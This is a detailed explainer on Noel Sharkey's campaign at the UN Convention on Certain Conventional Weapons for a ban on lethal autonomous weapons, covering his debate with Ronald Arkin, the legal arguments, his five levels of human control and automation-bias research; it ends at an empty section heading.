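# Noel Sharkey's advocacy on autonomous weapons at the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons

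## Who is Noel Sharkey, and what are the Geneva talks he addressed?

Noel Sharkey, born in Belfast in 1948, is a computer scientist and emeritus professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield. From 2014 he spoke repeatedly at the United Nations in Geneva to diplomats discussing autonomous weapons, which, once launched, select targets and apply force without meaningful human control. UN documents call them "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS. Sharkey wanted states to outlaw them by treaty. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), and after twelve years they have produced no binding rules.

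Sharkey's academic work was in machine learning and cognitive science, and he holds a doctorate in psychology as well as his engineering qualifications. Many British people know him better as the head judge of the television series *Robot Wars*. Since about 2006 he has written on governments' duties to the public when they use robots in war and policing. In 2009 he founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) with the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the philosophers Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow. Sharkey chairs the group, whose members are mostly academics in robotics, law, philosophy and international relations. ICRAC then helped found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that launched publicly in spring 2013 and calls for a ban on autonomous weapons. ICRAC is easily confused with the ICRC, the International Committee of the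 Red Cross, which also speaks at the talks but has no connection with Sharkey's group.

### How the convention works

The CCW aims to protect civilians from the indiscriminate effects of conventional weapons and to spare combatants needlessly severe injuries, according to the ICRC's *Meeting of States Parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015). The convention is a framework, and its rules on particular weapons are in five protocols, separate agreements that a state can accept or decline within limits. States could therefore ban autonomous weapons by adding a sixth protocol, as campaigners asked, without rewriting the treaty.

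They had a precedent in Protocol IV, which prohibited blinding laser weapons in 1995, before any army had put them into service. In *Report on Activities*, Mary Wareham (2014) of Human Rights Watch, who coordinated the campaign, describes how often the protocol came up at the first Geneva meeting on autonomous weapons. Ecuador called it an excellent example, and the Holy See took from it the need to act before a technology spreads. Mines Action Canada, a member of the campaign, gave out pens and a leaflet about the protocol. Wareham's account is a participant's, though it draws on delegations' posted statements and notes by several observers.

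The protocol shows that CCW states can ban a weapon in advance, but it is less clear how far the parallel with autonomous weapons extends. A laser built to blind people is a particular device, whereas autonomy is a property that a missile, a drone or a gun turret can have to varying degrees. A ban would have to draw a line somewhere on that spectrum, and the United States told the same meeting that there were "no clean dividing lines" along it.

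CCW meetings decide by consensus, so in practice any single state party can block a decision. The rule has some appeal for anyone who wants the major military powers inside a treaty, since those powers must at least acquiesce to whatever passes, but it also makes it easy for talks to fail. Review Conferences, held about every five years, can set new mandates. Ziegler (2026) reported in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that at the November 2026 conference, the 128 states parties could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban.

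Groups such as ICRAC have no vote and cannot block decisions, but they can speak in the meetings. In May 2014 the campaign had its own nameplate in the room, and nine non-governmental organisations made opening statements after the states, the UN's disarmament research institute and the ICRC. In the thematic sessions that followed, they questioned the experts and answered points from delegations. They could also hold side events, which were briefings in a nearby room during a break, where diplomats listened and asked questions. Wareham counted more than 100 delegates at each of the campaign's four side events that week. Campaigners also met delegations privately. All this access depends on the states, and a dispute over observer rights disrupted the start of the 2026 Review Conference, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026).

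### How autonomous weapons reached the CCW

The subject came to the CCW from the UN Human Rights Council. On 30 May 2013 Christof Heyns, a South African law professor who was then the UN's Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, presented a report to the Council on "lethal autonomous robots". He called for a moratorium until states had agreed on new international law. Twenty states replied, and several, including Brazil, France, Pakistan, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States, said the CCW should take up the matter.

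The choice of forum mattered because the CCW deals with weapons in armed conflict and decides by consensus, while the Human Rights Council can also look at policing and can pass a resolution by majority vote. At the 2014 CCW meeting, Brazil said that work there should not stop other UN bodies from acting, and Heyns, speaking in a personal capacity, also wanted the human rights bodies to stay involved.

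In October 2013, sixteen states backed the CCW option at the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee. France's ambassador, Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel, who was about to chair the CCW's annual meeting, signalled that he would propose a mandate. Any state could have blocked it, but the meeting adopted it on 15 November 2013, less than six months after the first debate in the Human Rights Council. By then, 44 states had spoken publicly on the subject.

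The mandate provided only for a four-day informal meeting of experts in May 2014 to "discuss the questions related to emerging technologies" in the area of LAWS. It did not allow states to negotiate. The chair would report on the meeting "under his own responsibility", so governments were not bound by the report or even committed to the view that it described the discussion fairly.

Two more informal meetings followed, in April 2015 and April 2016. Outside experts opened each thematic session with presentations, and states and other participants responded. Attendance was high for such a meeting, with representatives of 90 countries in 2015 (Wareham, 2015, *Report on Activities*). ICRAC and the rest of the campaign wanted a more formal body, a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). The CCW had used such groups for landmines, explosive remnants of war and cluster munitions. Wareham argued that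 a GGE would help smaller and poorer states, because the UN would translate the key documents, and that it could prepare the way for negotiations.

States agreed at the 2016 Review Conference to create a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems. It first met from 13 to 17 November 2017 and has met every year since, with states outside the convention and non-governmental organisations free to attend. Its powers are limited. Even under the mandate for 2024 and 2025, its task was only to formulate, by consensus, elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", as quoted in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. That instrument could be a treaty or a non-binding declaration.

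### The legal terms

Much of the argument in Geneva uses terms from international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs how parties fight an armed conflict, whoever started it. Two of its rules come up constantly. Distinction requires attackers to target only combatants and military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

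Suppose an army finds a rocket launcher beside an occupied block of flats. The rule of distinction requires the army to establish that the launcher is a military objective, which it plainly is. The rule of proportionality requires it to weigh the likely deaths in the flats against the value of destroying the launcher at that moment. IHL supplies no formula for this, and the answer may change if the launcher is about to fire or if the residents have left. The rule of precaution requires the army to verify the target, choose means that reduce civilian harm, and call off the attack if the facts change. Sharkey and his opponents disagreed about whether a machine could ever do these things, and whether it should if it could.

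The talks also needed a way to identify the weapons under discussion, but most delegations in 2014 thought it too early to agree on a definition. The ICRC suggested that states look at a weapon's critical functions (acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets) rather than search for a boundary between "automated" and "autonomous". Under this approach, a vehicle that finds its own way across a field would raise no special concern, but one that also selects a person and shoots would.

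Sharkey adopted the idea in a shorter form, in which the critical functions are selecting a target and applying force to it. He told the GGE on 10 April 2018 that this definition was sufficient and that the computing technique behind the autonomy made no difference (full text in ICRAC's *Statements*). On this view, a neural network and a few lines of conventional code are treated the same if they choose whom to attack, so the definition will not go out of date with the next advance in AI. A drawback is that it also covers some existing defensive systems, which fire at incoming missiles without waiting for a person. ICRAC had conceded in a closing statement in May 2014 that a general ban might leave room for certain purely defensive, automated systems (ICRAC, 2014).

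### When Sharkey spoke, and when others did

Sharkey took part in the preparatory conferences that governments and institutes held before the first Geneva meeting, and he was one of the 18 experts invited to present there. His documented appearances at the CCW itself are these:

- 13 May 2014, informal meeting of experts: invited debater, opposite the American roboticist Ronald Arkin.
- 13 November 2014, annual meeting of states parties: statement for ICRAC.
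- 17 April 2015, informal meeting of experts: announced speaker at a campaign side event.
- 15 November 2017, first session of the GGE: statement for ICRAC.
- 10 April 2018, GGE: short statement for ICRAC on definitions, and publication of his working paper on human control.
- 11 April 2018, GGE: statement for ICRAC on human control, and a talk at a campaign side event.
- 29 August 2018, GGE: general statement for ICRAC.

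The annual meeting of states parties decides whether the talks continue and in what form. Sharkey addressed it on 13 November 2014, the day before it was due to settle the next mandate. In his statement, which ICRAC (2014) published in full, he asked for a GGE. The informal meetings and the GGE sessions gave him more time to discuss technical questions, but no comparable decision to influence.

Some of Sharkey's appearances are better documented than others. ICRAC published his statements of November 2014 and 2018 in full under his name, and ICRAC (2017) identifies him as the speaker on 15 November 2017. For the debate with Arkin, the official line-up in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2014 CCW Meeting of Experts* gives the title, "The pros and cons of LAWS", and Wareham summarizes what each man argued.

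The 2015 entry has the weakest evidence. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Fully autonomous weapons are not "inevitable"* (2015), an invitation to a lunchtime briefing, lists Sharkey as one of four speakers. Wareham confirms that the campaign held a side event that day but does not mention him as a speaker. Sharkey did record podcast interviews around the meeting, including one with Michael Meier, the head of the US delegation. But no record shows what he said at the briefing, or that he gave a plenary statement that week.

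A smaller doubt concerns the date of the April 2018 side event. Digital Watch's *Meaningful human control of weapons systems* (2018), a report on the event that summarises Sharkey's talk, carries the date 12 April. But Sharkey had told the GGE on 10 April that the event would take place on Wednesday, which was the 11th.

There is no record of Sharkey appearing at the talks in 2016. According to ICRAC's news archive, Altmann, as deputy chair, gave the group's opening statement on 12 April. ICRAC's published statements include none by Sharkey after August 2018. The collection runs to May 2025 but has no entries between March 2019 and April 2025, so he may have spoken in Geneva during those years.

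Colleagues spoke for ICRAC on several other occasions, and their statements are easy to misattribute to Sharkey because he was the group's chair and best-known member. Frank Sauer gave the closing statement on 16 May 2014. Mark Gubrud, a guest of ICRAC, gave the opening statement on 13 April 2015 (ICRAC, 2015), and Matthew Bolton gave the group's closing statement four days later (ICRAC, 2015). Thompson Chengeta spoke on 9 April 2018, the day before Sharkey's short statement. In August 2018 Elke Schwarz gave a separate statement on human control, and that November Roser Martínez Quirante addressed the states parties in Spanish. Asaro spoke for the group on 26 March 2019.

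ICRAC also reused its statements, which adds to the confusion. Schwarz's statement repeats, almost word for word, three conditions for human control that Sharkey had read out in April. Martínez Quirante's closely follows the outline of Sharkey's August statement, including the closing question about a new arms race. Some of what Sharkey said in Geneva was evidently the group's common position. The firmest evidence of his personal views comes from the debate with Arkin, from the working paper, which ICRAC's *Noel Sharkey* page lists under his name, and from a few sentences on 29 August 2018, when he told the chairman that he was going off script.

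## Why did he tell diplomats that machines should not choose targets?

Sharkey thought that machines could not reliably obey the laws of war, that letting a machine decide to kill was wrong, and that autonomous weapons would make wars easier to start and harder to control. His debate with Ronald Arkin on 13 May 2014 was mostly about the laws of war, the part of his case that has weakened most over time.

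### The debate with Ronald Arkin

Arkin worked at the Georgia Institute of Technology and had done research for the US Army on robots that would follow the laws of war. He and Sharkey had been arguing since at least 2010. In Geneva they spoke late on the meeting's first afternoon, after two introductory talks on autonomy.

Wareham gives the fullest account of the exchange, though as the campaign's coordinator she was on Sharkey's side. The Arms Control Association's independent report on the meeting, *Autonomous Weapons Stir Geneva Debate*, does not mention the exchange. Siegel (2014) writes in *Ron Arkin and Noel Sharkey debate lethal autonomous weapons at UN* that she looked for a video the next day but found none. She mentions that the UN had distributed articles to prepare delegates for the debate, but it is uncertain which ones. The best substitute comes from an expert meeting that the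 Red Cross had held in Geneva less than seven weeks earlier. Both men spoke there, and the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2014) includes a summary by each. Wareham's notes on the debate agree with these summaries.

Arkin compared robots with soldiers, whose ethical record he called "dismal". Soldiers take revenge for dead friends, misread unclear orders and shoot first because they are afraid. A robot need not protect itself, so it could hold its fire when unsure of a target. It could combine data from more sensors than a person can follow. It also need not distort new information to fit earlier assumptions, a human failing that Arkin linked to the USS *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. If robots eventually obeyed IHL better than soldiers do, fewer civilians would die, and Arkin thought there might be a moral duty to use them.

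He acknowledged that his laboratory had tested its prototype only in simulation, and he expected success "not soon and not easily", in narrow situations where robots worked alongside soldiers. He told the delegates that a ban would be premature, but he supported a moratorium until states had agreed on definitions and found out whether the humanitarian benefits were achievable. So neither man wanted armies to field robots that could not comply with the law, but they disagreed about whether to ban autonomous weapons before anyone knew whether they could comply.

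Sharkey said that decades of research had produced no reliable way for a machine to comply with the rule of distinction. Automatic target recognition, he had written for the ICRC meeting, worked only on military objects in uncluttered surroundings, such as tanks in the desert or ships at sea. It was considerably harder to recognise civilians or fighters who were *hors de combat* (wounded, surrendering or otherwise out of the fight). He expected sensors to improve, but said that methods for judging whether a target was legitimate were "not even in the pipeline yet".

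He had explained why in *Wishful Mnemonics and Autonomous Killing Machines* (2013), an article with the anthropologist Lucy Suchman. Programmers have no definition of a civilian that they can turn into a recognition algorithm. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions essentially defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant, which is little help where combatants wear no uniform. Similarly, the Israeli Harpy, a munition that circles an area looking for radar signals, checks each signal against a database and attacks if it is not friendly, but it cannot tell whether the radar is beside an anti-aircraft battery or on the roof of a hospital.

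On proportionality, Sharkey told the meeting that there is no quantitative method for balancing military advantage against civilian deaths, and that the decision needs an experienced commander. In their article, he and Suchman had divided the task into an "easy" problem, choosing and aiming a munition to limit the damage once someone has decided to attack, and a "hard" problem, deciding whether to attack at all. Arkin had argued that robots could calculate proportionality better than people, and Sharkey and Suchman replied that this applied only to the easy problem.

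Sharkey's third objection was that nobody could predict how the weapons would behave against an enemy who adapts. An opponent who learns what triggers a weapon can set it off against the wrong target, and no test programme can cover every trick. Arkin had assumed that a single country would use the weapons in limited circumstances, but Sharkey expected them to spread widely, with unknown results when rival weapons met. He also offered the delegates a scale of five levels of human control to replace the usual levels of autonomy.

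Sharkey and Arkin had also argued in print about the language used to describe robots. In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012), Sharkey called misunderstandings about what robots can do a major obstacle to preventing their use. He and Suchman gave Arkin's "guilt" function as an example. The robot keeps a number that rises whenever a person reports an ethical violation, and it stops firing once the number passes a set threshold. They compared this to a thermostat and suggested "weapons disabler" as a more neutral name. Their criticism of the name is fair, but a cut-off switch could save lives whatever its designer calls it. *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), a reply of sorts from Arkin, appeared in the next issue of the magazine that had published Sharkey and Suchman's criticism. Arkin's ICRC summary is an abridged version of it.

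When the chair opened the floor in Geneva, there was silence. Wareham thought the delegations were contemplating the arguments, though the hour may also have played a part, since it was close to six in the evening. Then Jody Williams, a Nobel peace laureate and campaigner, asked Arkin when the arms industry had ever made a weapon specifically to reduce civilian casualties. A Chinese delegate, speaking personally, was troubled that people were "trying to design even more lethal ways of killing". Sierra Leone's delegate asked Arkin why he was so optimistic about machines taking human life. Every question in Wareham's account went to Arkin. The audience may have found his position the harder one to accept, or the campaign's note-takers may have been more interested in the challenges to him.

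### The legal and humanitarian case for autonomous weapons

Arkin had more support the next day, when the meeting turned to law. Marco Sassòli, a law professor at the University of Geneva, saw several advantages in autonomous weapons, assuming that people could keep them predictable and that engineers might one day build one that tells targets apart as well as the average soldier. "Only human beings can be inhuman", he wrote in his summary for the ICRC. He argued that a robot cannot hate, panic or get tired, and that it can wait until the last moment before using force.

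Sassòli also disputed Sharkey's account of proportionality. He thought the law calls for an objective assessment of facts and that states should try to agree on a formula, which would help human commanders too. But he conceded that a machine could not judge the military advantage of destroying a target without constant updates, because that advantage depends on the commander's changing plans. He called this the most serious legal argument against weapons that stay fully autonomous for long periods. In practice, this puts him closer to Sharkey than his conclusion suggests, although his solution was to keep the machine informed rather than to have a person decide, as Sharkey wanted.

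Matthew Waxman of Columbia Law School denied that international humanitarian law inherently requires human judgment. He thought a ban was unnecessary and said it might itself be morally harmful if the weapons would have made fewer mistakes than people. Israel's delegation called the argument that machines could "never" reach certain capabilities "unfounded". It pointed out that people could restrict a weapon to particular areas, targets and tasks, and could program it to hold fire and wait for instructions when the situation was unclear.

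The US delegation argued that autonomy could already make existing systems more accurate, and that a future weapon might call off its own attack at the last moment if circumstances changed after its operators had lost contact with it. This is a good example, because no person could intervene at that point. However, the ban Sharkey wanted would not affect a function that can only stop an attack, because such a function neither selects a target nor applies force.

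Precision does not always require autonomy either. Some participants in the March meeting argued that weapons under direct, remote human control could deliver many of the same benefits. A drone operator is also out of danger, which weakens the comparison between a calm robot and a frightened soldier. Arkin answered that drone crews still make serious mistakes. Remote control also depends on a communications link that an enemy can jam.

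A robot's lack of emotion is not always an advantage either. Sassòli had written that robots do not rape. Heather Roff, speaking for ICRAC, replied that rape is often state policy, and Belarus warned that a government could program its weapons to kill every adult in an enemy country. A robot would carry out such a program without the reluctance a soldier might feel.

Sharkey dismissed predictions of humane robots as "hopeware", a word he used in an opinion piece, *Ban the killer robots before it's too late* (2013), and repeated to the GGE on 29 August 2018. He told the GGE there was "absolutely no evidence" that the technology would be able to comply with IHL in the future. He argued that states should judge the technology as it was, because if they invested heavily in speculation they would find it difficult to "put the toothpaste back in the tube".

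This argument works well against anyone who wants to permit the weapons now because of what they may do later. It is much less effective against Arkin, who also wanted to wait for proof. The toothpaste remark partly addresses this weakness, because if armies cannot easily give up a technology once they have paid for it, waiting also has risks. But this is only a reason to stop development early, and a state could accept it without agreeing that the weapons must be banned permanently.

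### The three classes of risk

In the same statement, which ICRAC (2018) published, Sharkey divided his case into compliance with IHL, moral values, and global security. He had made much of this case in November 2014, when he warned the states parties of an arms race, of interactions between weapons with secret combat algorithms, and of the unintended conflicts that might follow. He also said then that delegating the decision to kill crossed "a fundamental moral line".

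Under the first heading, Sharkey added evidence of bias in commercial AI, which he had set out the day before in *The impact of gender and race bias in AI* (2018), a post on the ICRC's law and policy blog. Machine learning tends to smooth away unusual examples, which is useful for steadying a robot's arm but dangerous when the unusual examples are minority groups. He described a Google demonstration in which people drew shoes to train a system. Most drew plain shoes or trainers, and the system later classified high heels as "not shoes". He argued that nobody would know in advance which people a targeting system would misclassify in this way, and that it would often be impossible to find out afterwards.

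He cited high error rates in face recognition. When British police used it to look for wanted people in crowds, 95% of the matches were false on average. In a test by the American Civil Liberties Union, the technology wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with photographs of people who had been arrested. In a study by Joy Buolamwini of MIT, three commercial systems misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women in 20.8% to 34.7% of cases.

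The police figure means that 95% of the software's matches were wrong, not that it misjudged 95% of the faces it saw. Suppose that cameras scan 100,000 people, ten of whom are on a watchlist. If the software finds all ten and wrongly flags one in every thousand of the others, it will produce about 100 false matches and ten true ones, so roughly 91% of its matches will be wrong. This arithmetic arguably supports Sharkey's case more than the bias does. A weapon that looks for a few fighters in a large civilian population faces the same problem, and it would need an extremely low error rate for most of its targets to be the right people.

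Under the second heading he gave reasons for the "moral line" of 2014. He said that no machine can recognise a human as a human being or understand what it means to end a life, and that a program's output is not a human decision just because a person wrote the program. Nor, he argued, is it enough for someone to be accountable afterwards, because a justified killing also requires whoever decides on it to reflect on the value of the life and the reasons for taking it.

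Under the third heading, security, Sharkey kept the concerns about an arms race and unpredictable interactions. He added that states would go to war more readily, that people would no longer be there to double-check a decision in a crisis, and that the weapons would reach groups outside any legal framework. Sharkey's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems aka "killer robots"* (2018) already includes the concern about easier wars, explaining that no body bags would be coming home. He seems to have written this one-page summary in late 2014, although it was posted later. Nils Melzer, a legal expert at the May 2014 meeting, answered this concern by saying that every new means of warfare that lowers the attacker's risk makes war easier in the same way.

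### What better technology could change

Sharkey accepted that machines would get better at recognising things than they were in 2014. The one-page summary says that their ability to discriminate "will gradually improve over time", and he conceded in his blog post that biased face recognition may also improve. These flaws are therefore reasons to keep the weapons out of service only until the weapons work.

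His 2014 description of computers is out of date. For the ICRC meeting he drew up a table of skills at which people were better than machines, including perceiving patterns, deliberative reasoning, inductive reasoning and applying experience to novel tasks. By 2026 AI systems can do all of these to some degree, and some of them better than most people. He also argued that a machine could not judge proportionality because the judgment is not quantitative, which made sense when computers were good at little besides calculation. Current systems can weigh considerations expressed in words, so the lack of a formula no longer rules them out, though they may not do this well enough to decide on an attack.

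General ability is also a poor guide to how a weapon performs in combat, where there is smoke, jamming and people trying to deceive it. Sharkey gave an example to the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee in June 2023 (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). REDOWL, a device that located snipers by sound, could swing round and shoot back at once. By his account nobody deployed it, because ricochets set it off and it might have shot friendly soldiers returning fire. He also told the committee that Kalashnikov had spent several years testing a targeting system based on machine learning. He believed that the Turkish Kargu-2 drone had been tested in Syria, but admitted he had "no real evidence" of it.

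Even in late 2026, reliable public figures on how often such weapons misidentify their targets in combat are hard to find. *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (2025), a post on the Red Cross blog, warns that biased systems could treat civilians as threats or fail to see them at all, and that the biases go beyond race and gender, but it does not measure how often this happens. Such figures are hard to collect partly because, as Sharkey pointed out in 2018, it is rarely possible to establish after an attack who the dead were and whether they were legitimate targets. Without them, we can't assume either that his 2014 assessment still holds or that better AI has solved the problem.

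Some of the difficulty with distinction may not be technical. Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36, who appeared beside Sharkey in 2023, told the committee that whether someone is a lawful target depends on context, not on any visible characteristic. Even someone carrying a gun may not be a lawful target. A machine would have to understand the situation, which is much harder than recognising the gun, though soldiers find it difficult too.

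The moral argument is different because greater accuracy would not answer it. When Sharkey said that no machine can recognise a human being, he evidently meant moral recognition, which is seeing a person as someone with rights, whose death needs a justification. The remark is false if taken literally, since software routinely detects people in images. If a killing is permissible only when the victim is recognised in this moral sense, then a weapon that never hit the wrong person would still be unacceptable.

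Better technology does not remove the security risks either, and it could make them worse. Two accurate weapons running secret software may still trigger each other, and the more effective such weapons are, the more states will want them. But these risks depend on how governments behave, and states might reduce them by agreeing to limits short of a ban.

A permanent ban therefore rests chiefly on the moral argument, with some support from the security argument. If compliance with IHL were the only concern, the sensible policy would be something like Arkin's moratorium, which would end when a weapon passed the tests. So it is a little odd that Sharkey opened his 2018 statement with compliance, the part of his case that progress in AI could most easily weaken. The US delegation had raised a difficult question for him in 2014, when it asked how the ethics would be affected if autonomous weapons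 would reduce civilian casualties. Someone who rules the weapons out on principle has to accept that more civilians would die in that case. In his published statements to the Geneva meetings, Sharkey rejects the premise and does not say what he would choose if it were true.

### Would a ban hold back civilian robotics?

Some delegates worried that a ban would hinder other research. In 2014 the Czech Republic saw difficulties in prohibiting work on autonomous weapons because of its close links to civilian robotics, and Switzerland observed that the weapons would draw on technology with many other uses. The subject came up again at the first GGE session, where Sharkey replied on 15 November 2017 that the prohibition he wanted covered only autonomy in the critical functions. He said it would have "absolutely no impact" on civilian applications, or even on other military ones (ICRAC published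 the text).

This is a convincing description of what the law would forbid. A company could still build self-driving cars, and an army could still use robots to carry supplies. The Czech delegation had itself suggested "strictly defined bans on certain operations", which is close to what Sharkey proposed.

Sharkey's claim of "absolutely no impact" is harder to defend, because he wanted to prohibit development as well as use. The software that lets a delivery robot avoid a pedestrian has much in common with software that could aim at one, and Sharkey told the same session that the technology underlying self-targeting already existed. Inspectors checking for banned weapons development might have to examine civilian research, or governments might restrict its export. These burdens could well be small compared with the harm he feared, but a state would have reason to ask about them before signing.

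## What kind of human control did he ask states to require?

Sharkey wanted a person to think about the target before every attack, with enough time and information to decide against it. He did not think approving a target that a computer had already chosen was enough, so his standard was stricter than keeping a "human in the loop".

In November 2017 Sharkey proposed to the GGE defining an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets "without meaningful human control". On 11 April 2018, in a statement that ICRAC (2018) published, he pointed out that it therefore makes no sense to talk about the meaningful human control of LAWS, since a weapon under such control is not autonomous. He called this a pedantic note, but it affects what a treaty would do. Under his definition, states can only ban LAWS or tolerate them. States could allow LAWS on condition that people control them well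 enough only if the term covered any weapon that selects and attacks targets on its own.

The definition he had given the day before, in a statement that ICRAC (2018) also published, depends only on whether people delegate the critical functions to a machine. This April definition and the 2017 one can classify the same weapon differently. Suppose a program picks a target and an operator approves it after a glance. The operator still decides whether to fire, so the weapon is not autonomous under the April definition, but it could be under the 2017 one if a glance is not meaningful control. The difference matters little because in 2017 he had also asked for a treaty that "ensures meaningful human control over weapon systems" in general, as the text from ICRAC shows. Such a treaty would prohibit careless approval whether or not the weapon counted as autonomous.

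### Automatic and deliberative reasoning

Sharkey complained in 2017 that nobody at the talks mentioned the research on human supervisory control, the study of how people oversee automated machinery. The following April he supplied a short guide, *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (Sharkey, 2018). It starts from the distinction between fast, automatic reasoning and slow, deliberative reasoning, which many readers know from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. People rely on automatic reasoning to ride a bicycle or play tennis. Deliberative reasoning suits tasks such as diplomatic decisions, but it needs attention and memory, so stress or time pressure easily disrupts it. Automatic reasoning starts first, and a person has to override it to deliberate.

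Sharkey lists four weaknesses of automatic reasoning that matter for targeting. People reasoning this way suppress doubt, so a possibly legitimate target seems certain to be one. They invent causes and intentions from fragments of information, and may conclude that people loading rakes onto a truck are loading rifles. They favour what they already believe or have been told, and when they favour a computer's suggestion, this is called automation bias. They also ignore missing evidence. In Sharkey's example, a man firing a rifle looks like an enemy fighter until somebody looks around and sees that he is shooting at a wolf that hunts his goats.

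### The five levels

Sharkey then ranked ways of sharing the work between a person and a program. He adapted the scale from engineering research, where such scales are common. *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, by Cummings and Guerlain, includes one with ten levels. At the top four, the computer acts by itself, and the levels differ only in whether it reports its actions to anyone. Sharkey's scale has a single level for all four. He had presented the same five levels to the ICRC's expert meeting in March 2014, but judged them less harshly then.

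| Level | What the program and the person do | Verdict in March 2014 | Verdict in April 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | Acceptable in suitable working conditions | The ideal |
| 2 | The program lists targets and a person chooses which to attack | Acceptable in suitable working conditions | Could be acceptable if the person really deliberates |
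| 3 | The program selects a target and a person must approve it | Could be acceptable with enough time | Unacceptable |
| 4 | The program selects a target and a person has limited time to veto it | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| 5 | The program selects a target and attacks without a person | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |

The change at level 3 matters most, because a weapon that waits for a person's approval has a human in the loop in the ordinary sense. Sharkey gave no reason for changing his mind. He wrote in 2018 that experiments had shown level 3 to produce automation bias, but the research he cited was from 2006 or earlier. In his view, level 4 has the further defect that the attack goes ahead unless somebody objects, whereas the law presumes in favour of protecting civilians.

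Sharkey used the man with the rifle only to illustrate missing evidence, but the example also helps compare the levels. At level 1, an officer watching the hillside sees the man and his goats, wonders what he is shooting at and finds the wolf. At level 2, a program lists the farmer with several other armed men. The officer can still look around if given time and the option to reject the whole list. If the program ranks the farmer first because he is the only one firing, the officer may well pick him.

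At level 3, the program presents only the farmer and asks the officer to approve the attack. The officer now needs a reason to refuse, and the wolf that would provide one may be outside the picture. The farmer stays alive while the officer hesitates. At level 4, the weapon fires unless the officer refuses in time, so hesitating kills the farmer. At level 5, nobody looks at the hillside before the weapon fires.

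An officer's chance of judging a target correctly depends on the view and the time available as well as on the level of control. An officer at level 3 with ten minutes and a wide view will probably judge correctly, while an exhausted officer at level 1, watching through a narrow camera, may not. Sharkey's 2014 verdict on level 3 is therefore easier to defend than his later one.

### What the person must be able to do

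The conditions at the end of Sharkey's paper deal with time and information directly. A commander or operator should:

- have full awareness of the target area and its context when starting a specific attack;
- be able to notice and react to changes since the attack was planned;
- take an active mental part in the attack;
- have time to deliberate on the target, the need for the attack and the harm it may cause;
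- have a means of stopping the attack quickly.

The paper calls these conditions necessary. On 11 April 2018, Sharkey condensed them into three and told the GGE that states should "ideally" follow them. That is a much weaker demand, although he wanted the conditions to apply to every attack.

In the same statement he distinguished control by use from control by design. Control by use covers what international humanitarian law and human rights law require an operator to do when choosing and attacking a target. Under control by design, engineers must build the weapon so that it cannot operate without meaningful human control.

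The history of Patriot, the US Army's air and missile defence system, illustrates why he wanted control by design as well as control in use. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who worked with the system for more than 35 years, describes that history in *Patriot Wars*. Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which the crew must authorise each engagement, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless they stop it. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance told crews not to use the automatic mode. Patriot had this mode largely because the software was available from Safeguard, an earlier defence against nuclear missiles. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched it on to engage Iraqi Scud missiles, and the Army came to rely on it. Crews stopped following the rule once the automatic mode seemed useful, which they could not have done if Patriot had been designed without that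 mode.

Sharkey also said that a weapon is already illegal if its design makes sufficient control impossible. That rule would not cover the Patriot missile system, because its crews can choose not to switch it to automatic mode. His demand that a weapon be *incapable* of operating without control therefore seems to go beyond existing law, and states would have to agree on it.

### The Tomahawk experiment

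To support his rejection of level 3, Sharkey cited an experiment by Mary Cummings, an engineer then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, on supervising Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight. By his account, operators at level 3 were significantly less accurate when the computer's recommendations were wrong. But the article he cites, *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006), discusses automation bias without reporting that experiment. He appears to have meant the experiment in Cummings's draft with Stephanie Guerlain, or a closely related one.

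The participants were 64 engineering undergraduates at the University of Virginia, who had about an hour and a half of training and passed a quiz. Each received a printed table of missiles in flight and chose which one to redirect to a new target. They did this twice, once with a plain table and once with a table that used symbols to rank three possible missiles. The computer's recommendation was wrong for half of the participants, because they had intelligence that its algorithm could not take into account.

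The students decided faster with the recommendations (p < .001), but their overall accuracy did not change significantly (p = .222). When they had recommendations, they made significantly more errors if the advice was wrong than if it was right (p = .024). Cummings and Guerlain thought this suggested automation bias but warned that the test did not establish cause and effect. The problems with bad advice also included conflicting information, so they may have been harder regardless of the advice.

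The study doesn't fit Sharkey's argument well. The students chose from a ranked list, which is level 2 on his scale, not level 3. If the result counts against any level, it counts against one he was prepared to accept, although he did warn that ranked lists were "particularly problematic". The students were also choosing a missile for a target that someone else had already selected, and the study did not test whether they would notice that a target was illegitimate.

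Cummings describes other experiments that provide better evidence of automation bias. In one, by Linda Skitka and colleagues, 39 of 40 participants followed at least some incorrect automated instructions although they could have checked them. But in a later study, people who had to justify their decisions in a flight simulator showed less bias and did better overall. Experience alone does not reliably prevent the bias. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that interfaces contribute to it even among highly trained users such as pilots.

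A defender of level 3 could also point out that good advice helps. Suppose an operator decides correctly 80% of the time alone, 95% of the time with correct advice and 50% with wrong advice. The advice improves results overall if the computer is right in more than two-thirds of cases. But the operator still misses half of the computer's mistakes, which the operator is there to catch. The research therefore supports Sharkey's claim that approval can be an unreliable safeguard, but not his blanket rejection of level 3, because time, accountability and a better display might all make approval more careful.

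### The Patriot shootdowns

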